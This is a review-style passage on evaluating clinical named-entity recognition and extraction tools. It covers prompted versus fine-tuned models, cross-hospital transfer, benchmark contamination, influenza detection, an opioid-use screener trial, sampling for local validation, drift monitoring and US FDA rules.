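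*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on case reports with 113 concept categories. The best prompted model had a relaxed F1 of 0.337. Two BERT taggers trained on 1,672 sentences reached 0.836 and 0.841, and the eight larger fine-tuned language models reached 0.882 to 0.914. The prompts listed the categories but gave no annotated examples. A doctor given only that list would probably also disagree often with the annotators.

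### Scoring generated text

A prompted model typically returns a list of phrases and labels, such as "problem: chest pain". *PrionNER* (2026), a test on research articles about prion disease, explains that such systems don't usually give reliable positions in the text. If a note mentions "chest pain last night" and "no chest pain today", an evaluator can't tell which mention the model found.

Han and colleagues ignored the positions of phrases. They compared only the phrases and labels within each sentence and counted repeated pairs once, which reduced 15,119 marked mentions to 12,919. Their relaxed score accepted a match if one phrase contained the other. This method scores taggers and generative models the same way, but the scores are not comparable with the position-based scores of the i2b2 challenges.

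A length limit can also cut a generated list short. When the researchers raised the maximum length of the fine-tuned models' answers from 900 tokens to at least 2,600, relaxed F1 rose by 0.052 to 0.085. That gain is about as large as the models' lead over BERT, so setting the limit too low could have reversed the paper's main finding. Forcing the prompted models to produce correctly formatted lists made almost no difference for most of them.

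Sometimes a model gives no usable answer. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models whether each of 380 American notes showed any of 29 conditions. They left refusals and unclear answers out of the main scores. This hardly mattered for most models, but one older model from the Qwen family gave no usable answer 65% of the time. Its F1 fell from 58.7 to 5.4 (out of 100) when the researchers counted those failures as mistakes. A hospital should count them too, because a missing answer can leave a diagnosis out of the patient's record.

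### Convention or clinical error

A model may score low because it misunderstood the note, or only because it started or ended a passage in a different place from the annotators or chose a different category. *Extracting Patient History from Clinical Text* (Nghiem, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o could find details of patients' histories in 61 sample notes. GPT-4o matched 25% of the 1,449 annotations exactly, compared with 52% for the best fine-tuned tagger. It also returned 1,498 passages that the annotators had not marked.

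That study took its categories from American billing guidelines, which separate the "quality", "timing" and "context" of an illness. Some of the 1,498 extra passages may be real parts of a history that the guidelines exclude, but the counts alone can't show how many. GPT-4o also missed nearly half of the annotated items entirely, which is harder to attribute to how the guidelines define the categories.

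In *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan (2026) prompted five models to find sentences in discharge summaries that call for action after the patient goes home. In the reference standard, every sentence under "Discharge Instructions" automatically counts as a patient instruction. A model that also labelled an order to stop taking Lasix as a medication change could therefore be marked wrong for a sensible answer. In one list of discharge drugs, the annotators marked two antibiotics as needing follow-up but not aspirin or oxycodone.

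The models also made clinical mistakes, such as often missing a sentence recording that doctors had started the patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, and set a target range for a clotting test. The sentence contains no explicit instruction, but the patient will need regular blood tests, and skipping those tests could be dangerous.

Dalmia and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 was better than a fine-tuned BERT model at finding sentences that call for action. The comparison looks mistaken because it sets GPT-5.2's average over two classes, 0.895, against a BERT figure of 0.668 that appears to be an average over seven categories of action. The paper also gives both models' F1 for actionable sentences, and BERT's is higher, at 0.866 to GPT-5.2's 0.813. BERT also did better at sorting the sentences into categories.

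A prompt can supply some of the missing conventions. In *MedicalBench*, Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a discharge summary supported a given diagnosis. When the prompt told GPT-5 to include conditions that the note only implied, such as obesity in a patient with a body mass index of 37, its recall rose from 0.24 to 0.50 and its F1 from 0.33 to 0.56. The model's medical knowledge had not changed, so the first score was low mostly because the question was unclear. Clear definitions also helped with negation in the Taiwanese radiology reports, where prompted models came close to locally trained ones.

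### A comparison with one source held out

Hu and colleagues annotated 1,588 notes under one set of guidelines: 1,342 from UT Physicians, a medical group in Texas; 146 from MTSamples, a public collection of sample reports; 50 from MIMIC-III; and 50 from i2b2. They used the i2b2 notes only for testing, to see how fine-tuned models performed on an unfamiliar source.

The models had to find entities, meaning problems, tests, drugs and other treatments. In a second task, they had to find relations, which link an entity to details such as a drug's dose or a problem's location in the body. The table gives exact F1 for BERT and for LLaMA-3-70B, the largest of the newer LLaMA models.

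| Test notes | Training notes from that source | Entities: BERT | Entities: LLaMA | Relations: BERT | Relations: LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.921 | 0.932 | 0.898 | 0.937 |
| MTSamples | 96 | 0.833 | 0.876 | 0.670 | 0.795 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.808 | 0.858 |
| i2b2 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.872 | 0.703 | 0.744 |

Between the main source and i2b2, BERT lost 12.3 points on entities and 19.5 on relations. LLaMA, the larger model, lost about half as much on entities (6.0) but almost as much on relations (19.3). About half of each model's loss on entities came from phrase boundaries, since relaxed scoring reduces it to 6.1 points for BERT and 3.2 for LLaMA.

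LLaMA's lead over BERT on the i2b2 notes is good evidence that it handles them better, because both models were tested on the same text. The size of the drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the i2b2 notes may be more difficult. Separating difficulty from poor transfer would have required a model trained on i2b2 notes annotated under the same guidelines, but the researchers had annotated only 50 and used them all for testing.

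BERT's entity F1 of 0.921 on the UT Physicians notes probably owed a lot to the 1,292 local training notes. When the researchers trained BERT on the 25 MIMIC-III training notes alone, its entity F1 was 0.818 on MIMIC-III, 0.783 on i2b2 and 0.661 on UT Physicians, so the Texas notes were not easy for every model. Hospital notes might still be harder than the Texas notes, because both models did about as well on entities in i2b2 as in MIMIC-III, even though 25 of the training notes came from MIMIC-III.

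Some of the i2b2 notes came from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied MIMIC-III. This overlap may explain why 25 MIMIC-III notes were enough to bring BERT within two points of the score it reached after training on all 1,413. Performance could drop more at a hospital with no connection to the training data.

Some of the 19-point loss on the i2b2 notes may come from their having fewer easy relations. Negated problems, which often have an obvious cue such as "no", make up only 8% of the relations in the i2b2 notes, compared with 23% in the UT Physicians test notes.

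LLaMA scored higher than BERT but was much slower. On the i2b2 notes, BERT took 1.6 seconds per note on one graphics processor, while LLaMA-3-70B took 35.7 seconds on two. At those rates, a million notes would take BERT about 19 days and LLaMA-3-70B nearly 14 months. A smaller version, LLaMA-3-8B, took 6.7 seconds per note and still scored 0.852 on i2b2 entities. Hu and colleagues recommend BERT for hospitals that already have plenty of annotated notes, and large language models for those with few. Their advice is sensible for the models they tested, though newer hardware and models have probably changed the processing times.

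### A Japanese test in both directions

*Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems* (Shimizu et al., 2025) included the comparison that the i2b2 test lacked. The task was to find disease names in two sets of Japanese documents, published case reports and progress notes, annotated under the same guidelines. The researchers trained BERT and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each set and tested them on both. The table gives exact F1 out of 100.

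| Training documents | Test documents | BERT | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Case reports | 73.7 | 78.4 |
| Case reports | Progress notes | 59.8 | 69.8 |
| Progress notes | Progress notes | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| Progress notes | Case reports | 55.5 | 67.2 |

Models trained on case reports scored lower on progress notes than on case reports, by 13.9 points for BERT and 8.6 for LLaMA. The third row shows that the progress notes were not harder in themselves. Training on them instead of on case reports raised BERT's score on them by 20 points and LLaMA's by 12. On case reports, training on case reports instead of progress notes raised the scores by 18 and 11 points. LLaMA therefore lost about 40% less than BERT when trained on either type of document and tested on the other.

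Ten doctors wrote the progress notes, each writing up the same ten exam-style cases in the style they used at work, so the notes did not come from real patients' records. If the study did not keep all the notes on a case together when it split them into training and test sets, a model could have trained on other doctors' versions of the test cases. The scores in the third row would then be too high, and the true drop in performance from moving between document types would be smaller than these differences.

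GPT-4o, prompted with the annotation guidelines and one annotated example, scored 53.4 on case reports and 49.9 on progress notes. Its score fell little because it had not trained on either, but even BERT outscored it on the unfamiliar progress notes. A small drop between hospitals is therefore not enough to recommend a tool, since a system can perform equally poorly at all of them. Requiring exact boundaries probably lowered all the scores. When two annotators independently marked ten of the progress notes, their agreement was 0.70 on exact boundaries and 0.82 on overlapping ones.

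### Open-weight models and human agreement

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers because the developer publishes the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training). Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested 15 such models on pathology and radiology reports from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. They covered six extraction tasks, such as recording the grade of a soft-tissue tumour, and tried six ways of prompting without fine-tuning.

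| Group | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Over 150 billion | 0.78 |
| Medium | 40 to 150 billion | 0.77 |
| Small | 4 to 40 billion | 0.77 |
| Tiny | 4 billion or fewer | 0.57 |
| Medical | 27 to 70 billion | 0.73 |

The scores combine several measures, including accuracy for categories and similarity of meaning for free text, so they cannot be compared with F1 scores. Beyond the smallest models, size made little difference. Medical models did no better than general ones. Dividing a task into linked questions, with later ones depending on earlier answers, improved scores by about 13% on average over a plain instruction.

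The best combination of model and prompt scored close to the annotators' agreement with one another. It scored 0.81 on melanoma reports, compared with 0.76 for the annotators, and 0.85 on brain scans, compared with 0.88. Spaanderman and colleagues call this performance comparable to that of expert annotators, which is too generous. They compared the models with the settled answers but the annotators with each other, which favours the models. They also picked the best of 90 combinations for each use on the same reports they used to score it.

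Very small models can produce too many false positives. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared open models with a manual review of the records of 10,659 hospital patients in Calgary. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had a recall of 0.97 but a precision of 0.4. Staff who checked its output would have to reject three entries for every two they kept.

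Among the larger models, open ones can match older commercial ones. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, the open Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 72.5, compared with 72.2 for the better of two Claude 3.5 versions and 70.7 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 had the highest precision of the commercial models, at 83.1, but found only 60.9% of the conditions. A medical student labelled the notes from one hospital and a first-year resident labelled those from the other, both supervised by a senior radiologist. Each note had only one reader, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

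*BRIDGE* has the widest coverage, with 87 tasks in nine languages, including some from i2b2 and n2c2. The best of the 95 models averaged 44.8 out of 100 without examples, and the best with five examples in the prompt averaged 55.5. Even randomly chosen examples improved the scores of 91 models. One possible explanation is that models often interpreted the text correctly but, without examples, gave answers in the wrong form for the corpus. The average covers tasks as different as finding drug names and predicting diagnoses, so a hospital can't use it to judge how well a model would do at either.

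### Models released in 2026

Recent tests are harder than the i2b2 tasks. In *MedicalBench*, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude-fable-5 had the best F1, at only 0.62. Yang and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by looking for diagnoses that hospital coders had assigned but two earlier OpenAI models had judged unsupported by the note. Medical annotators then decided which were supported. The final set has 352 supported diagnoses and 471 unsupported ones, many of them chosen to be confusingly similar to the right answer.

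F1 is a poor summary of this test. A program that answered "yes" to every question would have a precision of 0.43, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.60, almost equal to the best models' score. It would be useless in a hospital, whereas the models do distinguish supported from unsupported diagnoses. GPT-5 had a lower F1, 0.56, but answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the always-yes program. Because of how the researchers chose the cases, F1 also doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary notes.

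Some reference answers also go beyond extraction. In one case, the experts inferred kidney failure from a list of drugs that included furosemide, which doctors also prescribe for heart failure. GPT-5 lost a point for answering that the note did not support the diagnosis. A hospital might prefer that cautious answer if the output goes straight into a patient's record.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested models on whole records instead of single notes. It used 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, finding 78% of the facts in the reference answers, compared with 72% for GPT 5.4.

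Omissions were a much bigger problem than invented facts. In a sample of 50 questions, the patient's record supported 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers. Only 43% of the facts in Claude Opus 4.7's answers also appeared in the reference answers, mostly because it gave extra details that were true. The models' scores improved when Cahoon and colleagues accepted several versions of a correct answer. In the setup that produced the 78%, the model received only as many recent notes as fit in its context window, so some of the facts it missed may have been in older notes that weren't included.

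Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, also generated the questions and reference answers. Doctors reviewed every question, which limits any advantage this gave Gemini. Language models did most of the scoring, after the researchers had checked the models' judgements.

Large language models still have difficulty with uncertainty. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over health records, scores models separately on "yes" answers, "no" answers, records that lack the information and ambiguous records. Opus 5 had the best average, at 0.703. Across 16 models, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 for "yes" answers but from 0.33 to 0.67 for ambiguous records. The assertion classifiers of 2010 were also weak on suspected problems.

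Results are much better when the task is to reorganise what a note already states. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries into tables, using fixed rules for simple sections and two Gemini models for complicated ones, such as past medical history. This cost €1,895, or less than one cent per summary, which makes the slow speeds of the LLaMA experiments look less important.

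Three doctors compared the output with the original text, reviewing at least 171 cases for each of ten sections. Accuracy per item ranged from 92.2% for test results and other findings to 99.8% for allergies. This method avoids penalising harmless differences in wording, but reviewers can overlook missing entries, as they can when correcting machine-drafted annotations. Past medical history had an accuracy of 95.2%, so a history with ten items has a 39% chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent.

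### Whether models have seen the test notes

A model trained on the test notes may score higher on them than on new notes, a problem called contamination. Developers gather much of their training text from public websites. The i2b2 notes should not be there, because researchers must sign a data use agreement to get them. But many research groups have had copies for years, papers quote passages from them, and someone may have posted a file online or pasted notes into a chatbot.

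There is little direct evidence on whether the clinical notes used to test models also appear in their training text. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched two open collections of training text for 10 random sentences from a set of clinical notes used to test whether models understand abbreviations, and found none. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since a sample of 10 could yield no matches even if as much as a quarter of the set were present (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

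Their counts of medical shorthand suggest that the open collections contain few real notes. "AVSS", meaning the patient has no fever and stable vital signs, appears 10,766 times in the MIMIC-IV discharge notes. The researchers estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a 2.3-trillion-token collection, use it in that sense. But nobody outside a company can search the training data of a closed model, and Jia and colleagues did not test Claude on the abbreviation set because of possible contamination. *BRIDGE* also looked for signs of contamination and concluded that most of its tasks were probably not in the models' training data.

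Training on the notes is also less of a problem than training on the annotations. A model that had memorised the i2b2 annotations should reproduce the guidelines' odd choices, such as marking "the cough" instead of "cough". The low exact-match scores of prompted models on other corpora suggest that they usually haven't learned such conventions, although this is weak evidence about any particular test set. Even without the annotations, training on a hospital's notes could raise a model's score by exposing it to that hospital's style. Some developers deliberately train medical models on MIMIC notes, which come from one of the hospitals in the 2010 corpus.

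Testing models on new notes is the best protection against memorisation. Cahoon and colleagues rebuilt their whole test using admissions from two years later and found that it was just as difficult for the models, which suggests that they had not memorised the first version. A hospital can get the same protection by testing a model on its own recent notes, provided it has never sent them to the model's developer.

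### Data-use limits on commercial models

The agreements that keep notes off the internet also restrict which models researchers can test. A researcher who pastes a restricted note into an ordinary chatbot gives it to another company, which may keep a copy. To meet the rules of PhysioNet, the platform that distributes MIMIC, Dalmia and colleagues used commercial models under zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not store the text. Schwethelm and colleagues used the Gemini models on the same terms. Other teams avoid the problem by running open-weight models on their own machines, which is partly why these models are common in published tests.

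Such arrangements take time and don't cover every model, so published results can lag behind what hospitals can buy. Mukherjee and colleagues published their study in November 2026, but its newest commercial model was from October 2024. Commercial models are also harder to retest because a provider can withdraw or change a version, whereas anyone with the notes can rerun an open-weight model from the same files. Hu and colleagues released their annotations for the MIMIC-III and i2b2 notes without the notes, so another team must get access to both corpora before it can check the results.

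A hospital can test a commercial model on its own notes without permission from n2c2 or PhysioNet. It needs a contract that covers how the provider handles patient data, but it would need one anyway before using the tool in care. It can then test the exact version and prompt it plans to use, which the published studies may not have covered.

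## Influenza detection and opioid screening: extraction used for decisions

Extraction scores weight every error equally, but a decision may depend on only a few of the extracted facts. A program that misses a patient's cough could still recognise influenza from fever and a sore throat. But if an opioid-screening program misses the only mention of heroin, the patient may never see an addiction specialist. An influenza project and an opioid project measured some of the effects of extraction errors on decisions.

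### Two influenza parsers

Doctors report influenza cases late and incompletely, so public health agencies would like software to find cases in emergency department notes. *The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability* (Ferraro, Ye and colleagues, 2017) tested such software at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which each run more than 20 hospitals.

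Doctors from both groups agreed on 70 relevant findings, such as reported fever and nasal flaring. In each group, an engineer and a paediatrician then wrote a parser, a set of rules that marks each finding as present or absent. Each team had 200 local notes on confirmed influenza cases, 80 of them annotated, and could not communicate with the other team. The researchers tested both parsers on 200 further notes from each group.

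They then passed the parsers' output to a Bayesian network, a model of how often each disease produces each combination of findings. The network uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a disease D given the findings F:

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

D had three possible values: influenza, another influenza-like illness, or anything else. The researchers trained four networks, one for each pairing of a parser with a hospital group's notes, so each network could adjust to its parser's typical errors. If a parser often misses coughs, for example, training can make the network give little weight to the absence of a cough in the parser's output. The final test covered a year of emergency visits, 182,386 in Utah and 238,722 in Pittsburgh, with laboratory results as the reference.

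| Notes | Parser | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUC: influenza or not | AUC: influenza or similar illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Utah | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.932 | 0.698 |
| Utah | Pittsburgh | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.936 | 0.748 |
| Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.954 | 0.766 |
| Pittsburgh | Utah | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.843 | 0.654 |

Even the local parsers missed more than a quarter of the findings, but the network still distinguished influenza well from all other reasons for an emergency visit. Influenza usually produces several symptoms, so the network can detect it even when the parser misses some, and many other patients have conditions that don't resemble influenza. Distinguishing influenza from similar illnesses was much harder with either parser.

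### Whether parser accuracy predicted detection

On the Pittsburgh notes, the imported Utah parser's F1 was 12 points lower than the local parser's, and its AUC for influenza was 11 points lower. Section headings caused most of the trouble. The Utah rules covered about 150 heading variants used in Utah but matched none of the headings in Pittsburgh, so the parser skipped large parts of the notes.

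The two parsers had the same F1 on the Utah notes, but the imported one was five points better at separating influenza from similar illnesses, even though its recall was lower. Ferraro and colleagues suggest that precision matters more when two diseases share most of their symptoms. The imported parser was more precise, particularly for absent findings (0.87 compared with 0.75), but the researchers did not test whether this explained the difference. F1 also counts all 70 findings equally, though some probably help much more than others to identify influenza.

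A large loss of recall was therefore a useful warning, but small differences between parsers were of little use in predicting which would detect influenza better. This evidence covers only one disease and two hospital groups. In a companion paper, *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems*, the researchers moved whole systems, including the networks, between the two groups. The Pittsburgh system's AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.94 in Utah, while the Utah system's fell from 0.93 to 0.87 in Pittsburgh. They again attributed the larger drop to the Utah parser's recall.

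Ferraro and colleagues call the imported parsers' performance reasonable, but whether it is depends on the use. If you pick one influenza visit and one other visit at random in Pittsburgh, the network ranks them wrongly 5% of the time with the local parser and 16% with the imported one. An agency tracking an outbreak might tolerate the higher rate, because it mainly needs to know whether cases are rising, and a steady error rate leaves the trend visible. That steadiness doesn't help a doctor deciding whether to isolate or treat one patient.

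The laboratory reference is also incomplete. Untested patients counted as not having influenza, and doctors tend to test the patients who look as if they have it. Some of the network's apparent false positives may have been real cases.

### Screening hospital patients for opioid use disorder

The influenza study used stored records. *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a tool that clinicians used on current patients at the University of Wisconsin's hospital. Asking every patient about drug use takes a lot of staff time, and before the trial the hospital had a formal screening process only for alcohol.

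Their 2024 preprint, *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults*, describes how the screener works. As staff file each note, extraction software converts its medical phrases into codes from the Unified Medical Language System, a catalogue of medical concepts. A convolutional neural network, which detects patterns among neighbouring codes, then computes a risk score from the codes in all the patient's notes so far. If the score is above 0.05 when a clinician opens the chart, an alert recommends a consultation with the hospital's addiction specialists.

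The developers trained the network on more than 35,000 hospital stays at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, in which patients had answered a standard questionnaire about drug use. An external test used patients from Loyola University Medical Center, also in the Chicago area. Wisconsin was therefore a new site in a different state.

A patient's score can depend heavily on a single phrase. In one example, a triage note about abdominal pain lists a past heroin overdose among asthma, anaemia, old fractures and other conditions. The note scored 0.675, far above the threshold. If the extraction software had missed the overdose, the score would probably have been much lower. But the screener recalculates the score with every new note, so a later mention could still trigger the alert. Patients with only one short note therefore have less protection from extraction errors than patients with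 many notes.

The researchers compared March to October 2023, when the screener was running, with the same months of 2021 and 2022.

| | Before | With screener |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with an addiction consultation | 1.35% | 1.51% |
| Patients given medication for opioid use disorder | 0.76% | 0.71% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, among consulted patients | 13.7% | 7.9% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, among all patients | 13.9% | 14.0% |

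The study was mainly a non-inferiority test, meant to show that consultations had not become meaningfully rarer. The screener passed, but the test was lenient. The researchers had expected a rate of about 3% and allowed a fall of half a percentage point. The actual starting rate was 1.35%, so consultations could have fallen by more than a third and the screener would still have passed. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of a consultation were 1.09 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.28), so the screener may have increased consultations slightly or not at all.

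The trial also did not compare the software with doctors. Clinicians could still order consultations on their own in 2023, and they ordered 233 of the 267 without using the alert. Those 233 alone amount to about 1.32% of stays, almost the same as the earlier rate. If the 34 orders made through the alert were all for patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed, the screener added roughly one consultation a week.

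The software produced 4,328 alerts during 157 stays, with a median of 10 per stay, and clinicians dismissed about nine in ten without giving a reason. Before the full launch, the team had surveyed clinicians who had seen the alert. All six who replied said it was helpful and did not disrupt their work, but six replies are too few to predict how a whole hospital will respond. Clinicians also overlooked some alerts, which the researchers attribute to the alert appearing only when someone opened the chart. The median time to a consultation order rose from 8.4 to 11.7 hours.

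The study did not directly measure how many patients the screener missed. The researchers estimate that 3% of inpatients have the disorder, which would imply about 530 stays in the 2023 period, compared with the 157 that produced an alert. The estimate may be too high for this hospital, but it suggests that recall in practice could be well below what the developers expected from earlier tests.

### What the fall in readmissions can show

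The readmission result attracted the most attention. The supplement to *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* gives adjusted odds of 0.53 among consulted patients (confidence interval 0.30 to 0.91) and 1.00 among all hospital patients. Consulted patients were such a small share of the total that even a large improvement among them would hardly change the hospital-wide figure, so that figure doesn't rule out a benefit.

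But the alert can't easily explain the whole fall in readmissions. Afshar and colleagues estimate that the hospital avoided 15.6 readmissions. At the earlier rate of 13.7%, the 34 patients whose consultations came through the alert would have had only about five. Most of the improvement must therefore have been among patients whose doctors ordered the consultation in the ordinary way. An alert might have prompted some of those orders too, but we can't tell from the study how many.

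The consulted patients had also changed. The share with liver disease fell from 10.7% to 5.2%, and the share with alcohol misuse fell from 32.0% to 22.5%. The analysis adjusted for an overall score of other illnesses, but such a score can miss differences that matter for readmission. Comparing only patients who received a consultation is also risky, because a screener that changes who gets one can change the average outcome without helping anybody. The covid-19 pandemic also affected who came to hospital and how staff cared for them during the earlier periods. Switching the alert on in randomly chosen wards first would have dealt with most of these problems.

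The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's summary, *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*, overstates the result. It describes the 47% lower odds as a comparison between patients the AI identified and patients clinicians referred, but the study compared everyone consulted in 2023 with everyone consulted earlier.

The same summary gives a saving of nearly $109,000. This looks like a cost mistaken for a saving, because it is very close to 16 times the $6,801 that the hospital spent for each readmission avoided, according to the preprint. The screener cost $355,700 to build and launch, then $106,100 to run for eight months. The preprint gives the average cost of a readmission as $16,300. If the screener really prevented 15.6 readmissions, it covered its running costs but not yet the cost of building it.

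### How many notes a hospital has to check

A hospital that wants to know a tool's recall on its own notes needs enough true cases. If the expected recall is *p* and the hospital wants to be within *d* of the true value with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a recall of 0.90 and a margin of 3 points, n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 true cases. If 4% of notes contain a case, the hospital has to read about 9,600 randomly drawn notes to find that many.

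| Margin | True cases | Notes to read if 4% contain a case |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 860 |
| ±5 points | 138 | 3,460 |
| ±3 points | 384 | 9,600 |
| ±2 points | 864 | 21,600 |

At two minutes per note, 9,600 notes take one person 320 hours, and a second annotator doubles that. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but a tool's errors tend to cluster within one patient's notes. Multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ corrects for this, where *m* is the number of cases per patient and ρ is the correlation between the tool's errors on one patient's notes. With four cases per patient and a ρ of 0.2, the 384 cases become 614.

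With random sampling, readers spend most of their time on notes that contain no case. In enriched sampling, the hospital reads a larger share of the notes that are likely to contain a case, then corrects for this by weighting each checked note by the number of notes it represents. If readers check one in ten notes in a group, each case they find there counts as ten.

Suppose a hospital divides 100,000 notes into three groups: those the tool flagged, those it did not flag but that have some other sign of a case (such as a relevant prescription), and the rest.

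| Group | Notes | Checked | Cases found | Each counts as | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 400 | 360 | 10 | 3,600 |
| Not flagged, other sign | 6,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 6 | 360 |
| The rest | 90,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 3,600 / 3,960, or 0.91. Without the correction it would be 360 / 420, or 0.86, because the hospital deliberately looked for missed cases. Uncorrected figures can also be too high, as they would have been in the Florida test of housing rules if the researchers had not made the correction.

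The other sign makes the method efficient. Reading extra flagged notes gives a better estimate of precision but reveals no misses, so it barely improves the estimate of recall. The hospital still can't skip the largest group, which contains 90,000 notes. If it reads 1,000 of them and finds no cases, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. That would mean 270 more missed cases and a recall of only 0.85.

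Random sampling becomes impractical when a condition is rare. At the 3% prevalence the Wisconsin team expected, finding 384 true cases would require reviewing 12,800 hospital stays, nearly three quarters of all those in the trial's eight months. If the hospital also wants separate figures for departments or patient groups, it needs enough cases in each.

### Drift after launch

A local test measures a tool's accuracy on the notes a hospital has at the time. Later changes in notes or patients can make the tool less accurate, which developers call drift. Ferraro and colleagues mention that drift can happen within a single institution. In their results, the Utah parser's recall fell to 0.53 where it did not recognise the headings. A new template or record system could suddenly change the headings in Utah too, which might reduce recall there by a similar amount.

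New diseases and drugs cause slower or less obvious problems. Covid-19 shares many symptoms with influenza, so a network trained before 2020 could classify Covid-19 cases as influenza even if its parser extracted every symptom correctly. The Wisconsin screener has a vocabulary of 37,317 concepts. If patients start using a drug that isn't among them, the extraction software can't pass the screener a code for it.

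The monitoring that takes the least work needs no annotation. The hospital counts things that should stay fairly stable, such as the number of notes received, the share with a recognised heading, and how often the tool reports each finding. Suppose a tool normally flags 4% of 2,500 notes a week. If the count varies only by chance, it should stay between about 71 and 129 nearly every week (three standard deviations either side of 100). A week with 50 flags needs investigation. The cause might be a broken data feed, a new template or a real change in patients, and only someone who reads the notes can tell which. An influenza detector should flag more patients in winter, so its limits have to change with the season.

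These counts can stay the same while false positives rise and true positives fall, so the hospital also needs to compare the output with something independent. Influenza tests are convenient because results arrive within days, although they cover only tested patients. Addiction consultations are a poor check on the opioid screener because its own alerts prompt some of them, which makes the screener look more accurate than it is.

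For most tools, someone has to annotate a fresh sample from time to time. Detecting a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.80 takes about 69 true cases (for an 80% chance of detection with a one-sided 5% test). At a prevalence of 4%, that means reading about 1,700 random notes, which a hospital might manage every few months but not every week. Rerunning the tool on a fixed set of old annotated notes is useful after each software update, since any change in the score must come from the software, but it can't show how the tool handles new templates.

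In Wisconsin, the analytics team also reviewed which concepts had contributed most to the scores. Such a review can show that a tool has begun to rely on something irrelevant, but it can't reveal concepts that the extraction software missed. Keeping the screener running required a full-time machine learning engineer for all eight months. This cost $101,400, which a small hospital might find harder to afford than the software.

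Records of how often staff overrule a tool can also help in evaluating it. One example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, though it is not purely an extraction system. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on federal rules for health software, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians' review. The reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Some of those may have been cautious referrals rather than mistakes, and the figures don't show how many requests the AI wrongly approved. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors for problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

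### What US rules require

No general federal rule requires a hospital to test a text-mining tool on its own notes before using it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software must meet four criteria to be excluded. One, described in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that it does not analyse medical images or certain signals, which seldom affects a tool that reads notes. Another, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

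A tool that shows the sentence behind each extracted fact could probably meet that last criterion. A score from a network with 12.5 million parameters seems harder for a clinician to review, unless the alert shows which passages produced it. A tool that qualifies is exempt from the FDA's requirements for devices, including any for evidence of accuracy.

In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance easing enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026). The next day, it withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026). The agency presented the changes as a way to promote AI, although the guidance never specifically mentions it (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

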